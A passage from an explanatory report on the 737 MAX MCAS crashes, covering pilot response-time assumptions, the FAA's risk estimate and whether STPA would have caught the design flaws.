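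As on the MAX, the Airbus engineers had identified the dangerous outcome. Their assessment listed a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract and rated it hazardous. They found only one way for false AOA data to cause this, which was two air data units being wrong at the same time, and calculated its probability as below 10⁻⁹ per hour. That figure could be correct, but it did not cover repeated spikes from a single unit.

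The ATSB found that Airbus had missed the problem in both its bottom-up and top-down analyses. In the bottom-up analysis, Airbus relied on the air data unit manufacturer's FMEA, which did not include this type of failure. Airbus knew that spikes happened, but had seen very few on any one flight. In the top-down analysis, which started from the pitch-down command, its engineers did not find the moment when the logic was vulnerable. They assumed that the logic could handle any failure of a single unit. The investigators found no sign that Airbus had formally recorded this assumption, but doubted that recording it would have led to more analysis or testing.

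The investigators judged the outcome hazardous rather than catastrophic because the loss of the aircraft was very unlikely. They also found the rate acceptable, at one such event in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, against a limit of 10⁻⁷. Airbus changed the logic despite these findings. A single event is weak evidence that the true rate is within the limit, because the usual 95 percent upper bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

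Airbus has a better excuse than Boeing, because the unit on flight 72 failed in a way that its maker had not foreseen and that investigators know of only three times in 128 million hours of operation. Boeing's calculations already included the kind of vane failure that occurred on the MAX. The A330 also had a safeguard that limited the damage, and the original MCAS had nothing comparable. The A330's computers were designed to detect the fault and would have switched to a mode with less automatic protection after two such pitch-downs.

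The investigators thought that Airbus could probably have found the weakness by systematically checking how the logic handled every type of input in each mode, especially during changes between modes. They considered this impractical for a whole flight control system but reasonable for a small, critical change. Automated analysis might not have helped, because engineers would still have had to describe the possible failures first. The investigators found little published research on how design engineers and safety analysts do this work, or on which tools and training would reduce their mistakes.

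## How well can pilots be expected to respond when automation fails?

Boeing's "major" rating for an unwanted MCAS activation depended on pilots responding correctly within about four seconds. A false angle-of-attack (AOA) reading set off MCAS on three flights, and the NTSB found that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Research on surprised pilots suggests that slow and varied responses are normal, but it is too limited for engineers to derive a better figure from it.

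### Where the four seconds came from

The four seconds, one to recognize a fault and three to react, began as an instruction to test pilots. FAA guidance tells them to wait before correcting a fault they have triggered on purpose, to allow for the time another pilot would need. The reaction time is shorter in some phases of flight, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers seem to have used this waiting time to predict how fast airline pilots will respond.

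The panel traced the three-second figure to July 1968 FAA guidance on autopilots. Crews at the time watched the autopilot constantly, so three seconds may have been a fair estimate. Autopilots have since become much more reliable, and pilots have less reason to watch them so closely. The guidance also requires a manufacturer to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time is less than one second, so a manufacturer that assumes exactly one second does not have to check whether pilots actually take much longer.

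Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately relieve heavy forces on the control column. This assumption came from the FAA's flight test guide, which concludes that high control forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration". On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the pilots had to hold such forces for about two and a half minutes.

Another assumption is that pilots can counter a failure with ordinary control movements and without exceptional skill or strength. This follows the wording of a US rule on automatic control systems, but the rule refers to the "initial" response to a failure. On the MAX, pulling on the column held the nose up at first but became inadequate as the stabilizer moved further. All of this guidance describes what an aircraft must allow a pilot to do, without measuring how pilots respond.

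### What the three crews did

The table compares Boeing's expectations with the three flights.

| Boeing's expectation | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim back after each activation | Yes | The captain did so nearly every time, the first officer only in part | Very little after the first; much more after the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim |
| Recognize a runaway stabilizer | After several activations | No sign that they did | After the second activation |
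| Switch off the trim motor and leave it off | Off, on, then off again | Never switched it off | Off, then on again |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The crew of flight 302 was the quickest to use the cutout switches. The recorded intervals from the start of the first MCAS command add up to at least 28 seconds, seven times what Boeing had assumed, even though the crew's airline had received a description of the symptoms four months earlier.

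Two of the three crews also turned the motor back on. The captain of Lion Air 043 did this while the aircraft was under control, and could quickly turn it off again. The pilots of flight 302 did it while they were struggling to hold the nose up and could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Boeing assumed that crews would follow the memorized procedure, which did not account for either decision.

### A runaway that kept stopping

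Boeing expected pilots to recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and paused for five seconds after each use of the thumb switches, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that the switches had solved the problem. The autopilot and the speed trim system also turn the trim wheel in normal flight, so its movement was not clear evidence of a fault.

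The same false reading also gave the crew reasons to open other checklists. The IAS DISAGREE alert suggested using the unreliable airspeed checklist, and ALT DISAGREE had its own. The crew of Lion Air 043 worked through both, as well as the runaway stabilizer checklist. On flight 610, the first officer looked for the airspeed checklist, which addressed a real effect of the fault but not the moving stabilizer. The stick shaker was even more misleading because it warned of a stall, which calls for lowering the nose, when the crew needed to hold the nose up against the runaway stabilizer.

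After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and the FAA issued its emergency directive the next day. Neither named MCAS. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, and that the agency wanted them to focus on recognizing a runaway stabilizer. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive's long list of symptoms did not identify the fault well enough, and that the signs differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer.

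Boeing's bulletin described the pattern, including the 10-second movements and the restart after 5 seconds. But it said the problem could occur "during manual flight only", which may have encouraged pilots to turn on the autopilot. The captain of flight 302 tried to do so three times before MCAS first activated. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, notes that the training manual also recommended using automation to reduce workload. Trying to engage the autopilot was inconsistent with a continuing stall warning, and the bulletin listed an autopilot that would not engage as a symptom. Even so, a pilot who had read both documents could see the autopilot as a solution.

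### The earlier warning from Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, had become blocked. According to the NTSB's summary of the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French investigation agency, the Airbus A330 displayed a succession of failure messages that did not help the crew quickly diagnose the blocked probes or connect the messages with the right procedure.

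On the MAX, too, one source of bad data triggered several alerts about its effects, but none identified the source. The MAX crews had an additional problem, because an automatic function was moving the tail while they tried to work out what was wrong.

The BEA recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for such cases. By February 2019, between the two MAX crashes, the recommendation had been closed with a response rated only "partially adequate". The difficulty was known before 2009, since an FAA team had reported in 1996 that secondary warnings on some aircraft made it hard for crews to pick out the main failure. US rules now require alerts to be understandable even when several appear together, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX's alerting system did not meet every part of the latest version of those rules.

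### What studies of surprised pilots show

The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites several studies that contradict the pilot recognition and reaction times that the FAA assumes. In FAA studies from 1997, 2002 and 2005, pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize a malfunction and respond. These were general aviation pilots, who mostly fly smaller aircraft and have less training than airline crews. A 2013 NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams is more relevant because it tested active airline pilots. They also took substantially longer than the FAA assumes, even when they expected the event.

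Test pilots have a further advantage because they know which fault is coming and what to do about it. They can still respond slowly, as Boeing's 2012 simulator trial showed.

The FAA defines startle, a separate effect, as an uncontrollable reflex that raises heart rate and blood pressure when a sudden event violates the pilot's expectations. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines, told Congress that startle "interferes with one's ability to quickly analyze the crisis". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2016 doctoral dissertation by Michael Gillen at the University of North Dakota, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities.

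That is roughly 8 to 15 times the four seconds Boeing assumed, but the two figures measure different things. A startled pilot can still pull back on the column or press a trim switch, and may do so quickly, because startle impairs diagnosis more than it impairs these simple actions. Startle also cannot fully explain flight 610, because the captain countered MCAS for about six minutes, long after the first shock should have passed, and neither pilot used the cutout switches.

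Workload is a better explanation for those six minutes. The NTSB cites a 2005 NASA review by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, which found from research and accident data that competing alerts can exceed pilots' mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. The first officer of flight 610 was reading a checklist aloud while answering controllers, and the captain was trimming against MCAS. This evidence explains why several alerts make errors more likely, but not how likely an error is with any particular combination.

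In 2023, several years after the crashes, GAMA was still calling on the industry to develop a method for demonstrating realistic pilot response times. It wanted representative pilots to be tested in realistic conditions, including surprise, and designers to use the results to change the aircraft where necessary.

### How a response becomes a probability

In certification, engineers usually treat the correct response as certain once they have judged it reasonable. The nuclear industry instead estimates how often operators will fail, using methods called human reliability analysis. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes, describes the steps that most of these methods share:

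1. Break the response down into small tasks.
2. Work out how each task could fail in the circumstances.
3. Give each task a basic error probability, often from simulator data.
4. Adjust it for influences such as training, fatigue and stress.
5. Combine the results into one probability that the whole response fails.

The table applies these steps to unwanted nose-down trim. All the probabilities are invented, and the last column assumes that surprise and several alerts make every error ten times as likely.

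| Task | Basic error probability | With surprise and several alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the stabilizer is moving | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Identify a runaway stabilizer | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Trim back, then switch off the motor | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Fail at one or more of these | 0.005 | 0.049 |

The last row is 1 minus the product of the chances of success. In the right-hand column, this is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 0.049, or about 1 failure in 20.

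Suppose that a vane gives a false reading 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and that the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails. The crash rate is then:

10⁻⁵ × 0.049 = 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is 490 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Even with the basic probabilities, the rate would be 50 times the limit.

Both pilots hear the same stick shaker and see many of the same alerts, so they may well misunderstand the problem in the same way. A second pilot may therefore help less than if the two made mistakes independently, in which case the chance that both fail would be 0.049 × 0.049, or about 1 in 400.

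The National Academies also point out that older methods treat a response as a fixed set of tasks and do not capture how it develops over time. This is a serious weakness when analyzing responses to MCAS, because an incomplete correction made the next activation harder to handle. A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes a timeline of the crew's actions and 20 factors that can change the error probability. The review suggests that the FAA evaluate existing methods like this one and develop its own if none is suitable.

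### The FAA's estimate after Lion Air

The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many accidents a known problem will cause if nobody fixes it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA's analysis of 3 December 2018, after the first crash, assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, reported that the other 99 were expected to respond successfully within 10 seconds.

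On that assumption, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it estimated would number 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years. The FAA had already accounted for the emergency directive in this prediction. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths.

If the other inputs stay the same, the number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail:

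crashes = dangerous activations × share of crews that fail

The FAA's result therefore implies 15.4 ÷ 0.01 = 1,540 dangerous activations over the life of the fleet. The next table varies the share of crews that fail. Its last column gives the estimated risk for the seven months until July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing's software fix. This estimate assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the fleet's 144,000 aircraft-years. With about 400 aircraft in service, the seven months account for about 233 of them.

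| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected crashes before the planned fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 3 | 513 | 0.8 |

Under the FAA's assumption about how many crews would fail, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 1 in 40. If 1 crew in 3 failed, the chance was more than 1 in 2. The estimate was good enough to show that MCAS needed a redesign, because it predicted 15 crashes even with an optimistic view of pilots. But whether the MAX could keep flying until then depended heavily on the share of crews that would fail, and the FAA had little evidence for its figure.

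The evidence available by December 2018 suggested that more than 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. Two crews had faced it, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two such events would be about 2 percent. After flight 302, two of three crews had crashed, which would happen about once in 3,400 sets of three events at that rate. Three flights, two of them on the same aircraft, are too small a sample to establish the true rate, but they make 1 in 100 look far too low.

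Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to let the MAX fly. He told committee staff that pilots "are part of the system" and that the directive was an interim measure while Boeing changed the software. His defense explains why the FAA thought it could wait, but it relies on the expectation about pilots that the Lion Air crash had called into question.

### Why specialists distrust these numbers

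Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". For an analysis of a different problem, he had asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would fail to respond properly. Their estimates varied enormously, so he chose 1 in 100 based on his own experience. He acknowledged that a different figure could have changed the outcome significantly.

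The National Academies found the same weakness in its review of TARAM. The method has no proper way to assess crew reliability in a particular situation, and the FAA relies mainly on engineering judgment when data are missing. The TARAM handbook gives no explicit guidance on uncertainty or on testing how much each input affects the result. The FAA declined to discuss its MAX analysis with the review committee, so these findings concern the general method.

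Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who served on the committee, said that the estimates "weren't plucked out of the air" but did not come from quantitative data. The committee recommended that the FAA start measuring how flight, cabin and maintenance crews perform in a wide range of situations. Until those measurements exist, giving a range of results, like the one in the table, is more honest than giving a single figure of 15.4.

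When engineers leave out the probability that pilots will fail to respond correctly and treat the correct response as certain, they in effect set that probability to zero, even though the uncertainty remains. The FAA's figure of 1 in 100 was a guess, but people could at least see it and challenge it.

### The dispute over the pilots

The final Ethiopian report on flight 302 named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and described their effect as unrecoverable. In its comments, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time.

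There is a reasonable case for this view. The pilots left the thrust high and switched off the trim motor before the aircraft was back in trim. After restoring power, they made only two brief trim inputs, although the thumb switches could have moved the stabilizer much further. The crew of Lion Air 043 had already landed an aircraft with a similar fault.

The fault makes some of these errors easier to understand. The captain had reason to keep the thrust high because his display showed too low a speed and the stick shaker warned of a stall. However, the first officer's instruments were correct, as SKYbrary notes, so the crew had the information to notice the excessive speed.

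Some critics of the design also support the argument about training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA make sure crews can handle an aircraft that is badly out of trim. A US law passed in 2020 ordered a review of assumptions about pilots and required it to consider manual flying skills and differences in training around the world.

Boeing relied on pilots more directly. At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018, a company official denied that a single fault could make MCAS fail, since the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft. Boeing maintained that the runaway stabilizer procedure worked whatever the cause. That is true once a crew has recognized a runaway, but knowing about MCAS might have helped them recognize it.

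The NTSB gave the main reply to the argument from airmanship in its 2019 report, where it wrote that experts generally agree designers should limit the consequences of any human error. This is compatible with its later criticism of the Ethiopian report, because an accident investigation should examine what the pilots did wrong, while a safety assessment has to predict how often the pilots who will fly the aircraft will make such mistakes.

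Better training would probably have improved the odds of pilots responding correctly, but not by enough to justify the original design. Even the FAA's optimistic assumption that pilots would fail 1 time in 100 is a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that the catastrophic limit allows for a design with a single vane.

Manufacturers also need to know which pilots to design for. FAA guidance allows them to assume that the crew is qualified and has trained on the equipment, but GAMA found no guidance on what counts as qualified. It proposed that manufacturers test with pilots who reflect the range of experience, training, languages and cultures among those who will fly the aircraft.

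## Would an analysis built on control loops have found the problem?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would probably have made the weaknesses of MCAS harder to overlook. Engineers who use it start with commands instead of failures, and ask when each command could be dangerous even if every part works. For MCAS, this leads within a few steps to the reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane, the repeated trimming and the pilots' confusion. But anyone who does that analysis today already knows about the crashes, and much of the evidence that STPA finds unknown flaws comes from people who developed or teach it.

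### How STPA works

In the method's handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what information comes back.
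3. List the unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation, including commands that nobody gives when they are needed.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about or why a correct command might have no effect. Engineers then derive constraints on the design from the scenarios.

Every controller in the diagram, whether a person or a computer, has a process model, which represents what it controls. For software this model is a set of stored values, and for pilots it is what they think is happening. If the model is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still give a dangerous command. In the handbook's example of an automatic brake, a wheel can briefly stop turning during anti-skid braking. The software then registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down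 the runway.

Analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists or the pilots would probably recover. Leveson and Thomas say the goal is not to "make assumptions about pilot capabilities and response". This rule matters especially for MCAS because Boeing, in its functional hazard assessment (FHA), counted on the pilots to respond.

### A control structure for MCAS

This example is a simplified analysis of the original MCAS. The losses are deaths, injuries and the destruction of the aircraft. Two hazards could lead to them: a stall, and a descent that the pilots cannot stop. The constraints are that the aircraft must not stall and that the pilots must always be able to stop a descent.

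The control structure has two controllers. The pilots are at the top of the diagram, MCAS is below them, and the tail surfaces are at the bottom.

| Controller | Commands | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Move the elevators with the column; run the trim motor with the thumb switches; cut its power; set the flaps and autopilot, which determine whether MCAS can act | Speed and altitude displays, alerts, stick shaker, column force, turning trim wheel, movement of the nose |
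| MCAS | Runs the trim motor nose-down, or back again | AOA from one vane, speed, flap position, autopilot status, use of the thumb switches |

The diagram already shows two weaknesses. First, the pilots and MCAS command the same motor, and the pilots' command overrides MCAS only until five seconds after they release the switch. Leveson and Thomas list such unresolved conflicts among the flaws that drawing a control structure can reveal. Second, the pilots receive no message that MCAS is active, so they have to infer it from the wheel, the column and the nose.

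### Unsafe commands of each kind

The handbook divides unsafe control actions into four kinds. The table gives an example of each for MCAS's nose-down command and applies the same categories to the pilots' cutout switches.

| Kind | MCAS trims nose-down | Pilots switch off the trim motor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | MCAS does not trim when a pilot is pulling toward a real stall | The pilots leave the motor on while MCAS keeps trimming |
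| Given when unsafe | MCAS trims when the angle of attack is normal | The pilots switch it off when the trim is working and they need it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | MCAS trims again before the pilots have undone its last command | The pilots switch it off before they have trimmed back |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | MCAS keeps trimming until the elevators can no longer hold the nose up | Does not apply to an on-off switch |

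Switching the motor back on is a separate command, and it is unsafe while the vane still reads high. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched the motor off before the aircraft was back in trim, then switched it back on while the vane still read high.

Boeing's hazard assessment included the first two entries in the MCAS column but had no separate entry for repeated activation, which is in the third row. Engineers using STPA would have to consider the timing of the command separately.

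### From scenarios to design constraints

The first scenario begins with false data. The aircraft is climbing normally with the flaps up and the autopilot off, but the left vane reads 21 degrees too high. MCAS has no other reading, so its stored values describe an aircraft close to a stall, and it trims the nose down. This gives a constraint:

*MCAS must not trim the nose down on an AOA reading that no independent information supports.*

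The constraint leaves the method open because Leveson and Thomas warn that choosing a solution too early can hide better ones. Engineers might compare the two vanes' readings or estimate the angle from other measurements. They would then repeat the analysis on the new design and ask what happens if both vanes are wrong in the same way. This leads to the stronger constraint that, whatever the sensors read, MCAS must never move the stabilizer so far that the elevators cannot hold the nose up.

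In the second scenario, the pilots misdiagnose the fault. MCAS trims the nose down, the captain presses the thumb switch, and the movement stops. The stick shaker is running and the two speed displays disagree, so the pilots conclude that the trim is fine and the airspeed is the problem. They open the airspeed checklist and leave the trim motor on, and five seconds later MCAS trims again.

Rose shows how the runaway stabilizer checklist could support this mistake. Its opening condition was that "uncommanded stabilizer trim movement occurs continuously". Boeing had recorded its assumption about how pilots would respond to continuous movement, but not the further assumption that a false MCAS activation would look continuous. The scenario gives another constraint:

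*After the pilots have trimmed against MCAS, it must not trim nose-down again in response to the same high reading.*

A design that meets this constraint remains controllable even if the pilots never work out what is wrong. A message saying that MCAS is active would also help, but only if overloaded pilots noticed it. Letting the pilots prevail is not always right, because in a real stall they may be wrong. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) points out that a fixed preference for either the human or the automation can be catastrophic. For MCAS, the risk of letting the pilots prevail is small, since Boeing itself rated the loss of the function as minor.

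In some scenarios a correct command has no effect, as when the first officer of flight 302 tried to trim by hand. An engineer who asked in advance what could prevent the trim wheel from moving the stabilizer might have thought of air loads at high speed. The engineer might then have required that pilots be able to turn the wheel at any speed and trim position they could plausibly reach.

### Rose's test of the standards

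In a 2024 MIT thesis, Rose used Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, a related method for investigating accidents, to find out why the standard safety assessment had missed these interactions. Rose identified four limitations in the industry standards, then applied STPA to the same systems to see whether it helped.

| Limitation in the standards | How it appeared on the MAX | What STPA added |
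|---|---|---|
| Human factors are poorly integrated into the safety assessment | Severity ratings relied on crews following procedures | A way to check the assumed responses |
| Engineers get little guidance on finding assumptions | Nobody recorded that false activations had to look continuous | New assumptions that had gone unrecorded |
| The methods are weak on accidents that do not come from failures alone | A vane fault combined with intended MCAS behavior | An assessment of whether the intended behavior is safe |
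| The methods are weak on loops | Each pilot correction allowed another command | A way to represent circular causes |

The second limitation is easy to underestimate. Rose observes that engineers list an assumption because they have some doubt about it. They are therefore less likely to write down and check an assumption that nobody doubts, even if the whole assessment depends on it.

The thesis is better evidence about the standards than about what STPA would have achieved at Boeing. Leveson supervised it, and Rose already knew the causes of both crashes. Boeing's engineers also asked about a single faulty vane and repeated trimming before certification, so part of the problem was that they accepted weak answers. STPA would have required them to work through those questions in writing, but a team under pressure could still have written that pilots would always trim fully back.

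Boeing engineers already knew the method two years before the company expanded MCAS. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that by 2014 they had compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees, and had chosen it to analyze hazards in aircraft systems for the new US air traffic system.

### The FAA-sponsored evaluation

Thomas and Van Houdt reported on an evaluation that the FAA sponsored after the crashes. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority ANAC and the UN aviation agency ICAO. More than 80 percent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The report came out in July 2024, and the FAA reissued it in May 2025 with a clerical correction.

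The participants learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. They compared their results with the conclusions that industry and regulators had accepted. They learned only afterward which safety problems had appeared in service. Thomas and Van Houdt say the participants found real flaws in designs, requirements and human interactions that independent teams using the usual methods had missed.

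In a survey at the end, more than two-thirds of those who answered each question agreed with it. Most respondents thought STPA would catch the automation and human factors problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, although some had missed part of the discussion of the accidents because it ran over time. All respondents said STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation.

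They recommended trial projects in which manufacturers would use STPA openly with the authorities. They also recommended guidance, training for the people who review safety assessments, and letting manufacturers use STPA results to demonstrate safety. Some wanted regulators to require STPA. One obstacle they saw was that a company that uses a new method and discovers a new concern has little reason to tell the regulator, because telling it may only prolong certification.

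The comparisons with problems in service are the strongest part of the evaluation, because the participants did not know the answers. But Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many flaws each method found or missed in these projects, or how many false alarms there were. The survey is weaker evidence, because its participants had just taken a course in STPA and, on the MAX, were judging a case whose outcome they knew. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors. Nobody tried the method on a full certification project.

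The report's most persuasive case concerns engine controls. In 2014, Rolls-Royce applied STPA to a control system that had already passed its safety assessment and flown for two years. The analysis found a potentially catastrophic shared failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behavior. Other aircraft received systems with the same purpose, which the FAA approved without STPA. Such a system later shut down both engines unexpectedly on two occasions during flight operations, in the way the analysis had predicted. The prediction came years earlier, so hindsight cannot explain it. However, the account relies partly on Thomas's own later presentation, and the analysis covered a similar system, not the ones that shut down the engines.

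This case is one of about 60 published uses of STPA that Thomas and Van Houdt summarize, nearly all of them favorable. Most were presented at STPA workshops, where a team that had learned nothing from the method would have little reason to speak.

### What the comparisons count

Leveson, who invented STPA, made the earliest comparison. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), she applied STPA to an aircraft collision avoidance system and judged the result more complete than a good fault tree that the research organization MITRE had made for the FAA. The handbook makes a much stronger claim, that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods did and more, at much lower cost. Studies by other researchers only partly support this.

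Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students had two hours of training in each method and then wrote safety requirements for the software.

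| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed requirements | 23 percent | 33 percent | 44 percent |
| Share of requirement types covered | 30 percent | 60 percent | 70 percent |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, but it took 23 percent longer than FMEA. Per minute of work, it produced only about 10 percent more requirements than FMEA. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

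The first row adds up to 100 percent because it shows each method's share of the requirements the students listed. It does not measure what share of the real hazards they found, and a method that encourages people to write more will score higher. The results also come from only nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis, so they are weak evidence of what a professional team would miss.

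Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference, concluding that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". They analyzed a car system that uses radar and a camera to warn the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. Their FMEA was broad, covering software defects, timing and errors at the interfaces between components. An FMEA of the MAX with that scope might also have traced the effects of the bad vane reading through the cockpit, so part of STPA's apparent advantage may come from comparing it with a narrow use of the older methods.

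The system closest to MCAS appears in Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*. Working at India's National Aerospace Laboratories, they analyzed a system that uses AOA sensors to shake the pilot's column and, if necessary, push it forward. They counted:

- 8 failure conditions from the FHA, 2 of them unique to that method
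- 12 minimal cut sets from the fault trees, 3 of them unique
- 31 unsafe control actions from STPA, 9 of them unique

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because failure conditions, combinations of faults and unsafe commands are different things. The items that only one method found are more informative, and they contradict the handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the other methods do. The nine new STPA items also need some caution. One of the two that Nanda and colleagues highlight is an AOA error during an extreme maneuver, with no warning to the pilots. Their FHA had already listed an AOA error without a warning and rated it catastrophic, so the STPA item seems to add the maneuver rather than a wholly new hazard.

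Other researchers have also ended up combining methods. In *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021), two teams worked separately on the same design for an autonomous ship so that neither method could influence the other. The researchers then proposed combining the two methods. The published comparisons give stronger support for adding STPA to the existing analysis than for replacing that analysis.

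### Objections to STPA

STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as parts do, so a probability for them would be misleading. One participant in the FAA evaluation wanted regulators to challenge numerical estimates of human error for the same reason. The argument is fair for design mistakes, but an AOA vane does fail at a roughly measurable rate, and a manufacturer has to decide how many to install. STPA can show that MCAS needs independent confirmation of the reading, but it takes a fault tree to show whether a second vane is enough if 1 percent of failures affect both. Nanda and colleagues therefore use the FHA for severity, fault trees for probabilities and STPA for constraints on the software.

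Another objection is that the results depend on who does the work. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team normally needs an expert facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects, and that success is limited without one. The FAA did not yet have enough staff with this experience. In industry reports, BAE Systems said STPA did not require extensive training, but L3Harris found it hard to teach without expert instructors.

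STPA's supporters point out that all hazard analysis depends on skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. But the need for experts also makes STPA harder to test, because supporters can blame a poor result on a poor facilitator. A fair trial would have to specify the team's qualifications in advance.

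The lists can also become very long. If each of a system's 20 commands is unsafe in three situations, and each unsafe action has five possible causes, engineers must review 20 × 3 × 5 = 300 scenarios. The handbook recommends starting with no more than about seven to ten broad hazards, linking every unsafe action to one of them, and adding detail later. Nanda and colleagues ranked their 31 unsafe actions by severity and likelihood. Ranking is necessary, but it can bring back the judgment that STPA was meant to avoid. If Boeing had ranked repeated MCAS activation by how likely pilots were to counter it, it could have ended up near the bottom of the list.

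A long list of unsafe actions may still have gaps, because the analysts must think of the situations in which a command is unsafe, such as a climb with one angle-of-attack vane reading 21 degrees too high. Leveson and Thomas say that their four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but this claim covers only the categories.

### Model-based safety analysis

The main alternative is model-based safety analysis, in which a computer does more of the searching. Engineers build a model of how the system behaves when its parts work and when they fail. Software can then introduce failures one at a time or together, calculate their effects, and in some tools generate the fault trees. An STPA control structure, by contrast, is a diagram that engineers reason about rather than a simulation they run.

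Even a tiny model can show what this adds. Take the earlier example of a pilot who restores only 80 percent of each MCAS movement. Keeping the same starting position, trim rates and pauses but varying that share gives these results:

| Share of each movement the pilot restores | Commands until the nose-down limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Never reaches it | None |
| 90 percent | 11 | 4 minutes 24 seconds |
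| 80 percent | 6 | 2 minutes 11 seconds |
| 60 percent | 4 | 1 minute 13 seconds |
| 40 percent | 3 | 46 seconds |

An engineer using STPA could identify partly corrected trim as a danger. The model also shows how quickly it becomes critical, and that any pilot who reverses less than the full movement eventually reaches the limit. If the design changes, as MCAS's did in 2016, engineers can update the model and rerun every case.

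A shared model also makes it easier to keep documents consistent. Nanda and colleagues put their FHA, fault trees and STPA into one model built with Simulink, a common engineering simulation tool, and linked each hazard to the requirements that address it. They report that this reduced the time they spent checking hazards against requirements by 30 percent over three rounds of tests.

Building the model and showing that it matches the aircraft takes work. Results can look precise even when the model lacks an important behavior, as with the Boeing simulator that did not reproduce the forces on the manual trim wheel. If designers and safety analysts use the same model, its errors may mislead both. Someone still has to decide to include a false vane reading, a pilot who trims only partway back and a wheel that becomes too hard to turn. Writing STPA scenarios first is one way to find out what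 the model needs to contain.

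## What has changed in the aircraft and in the rules?

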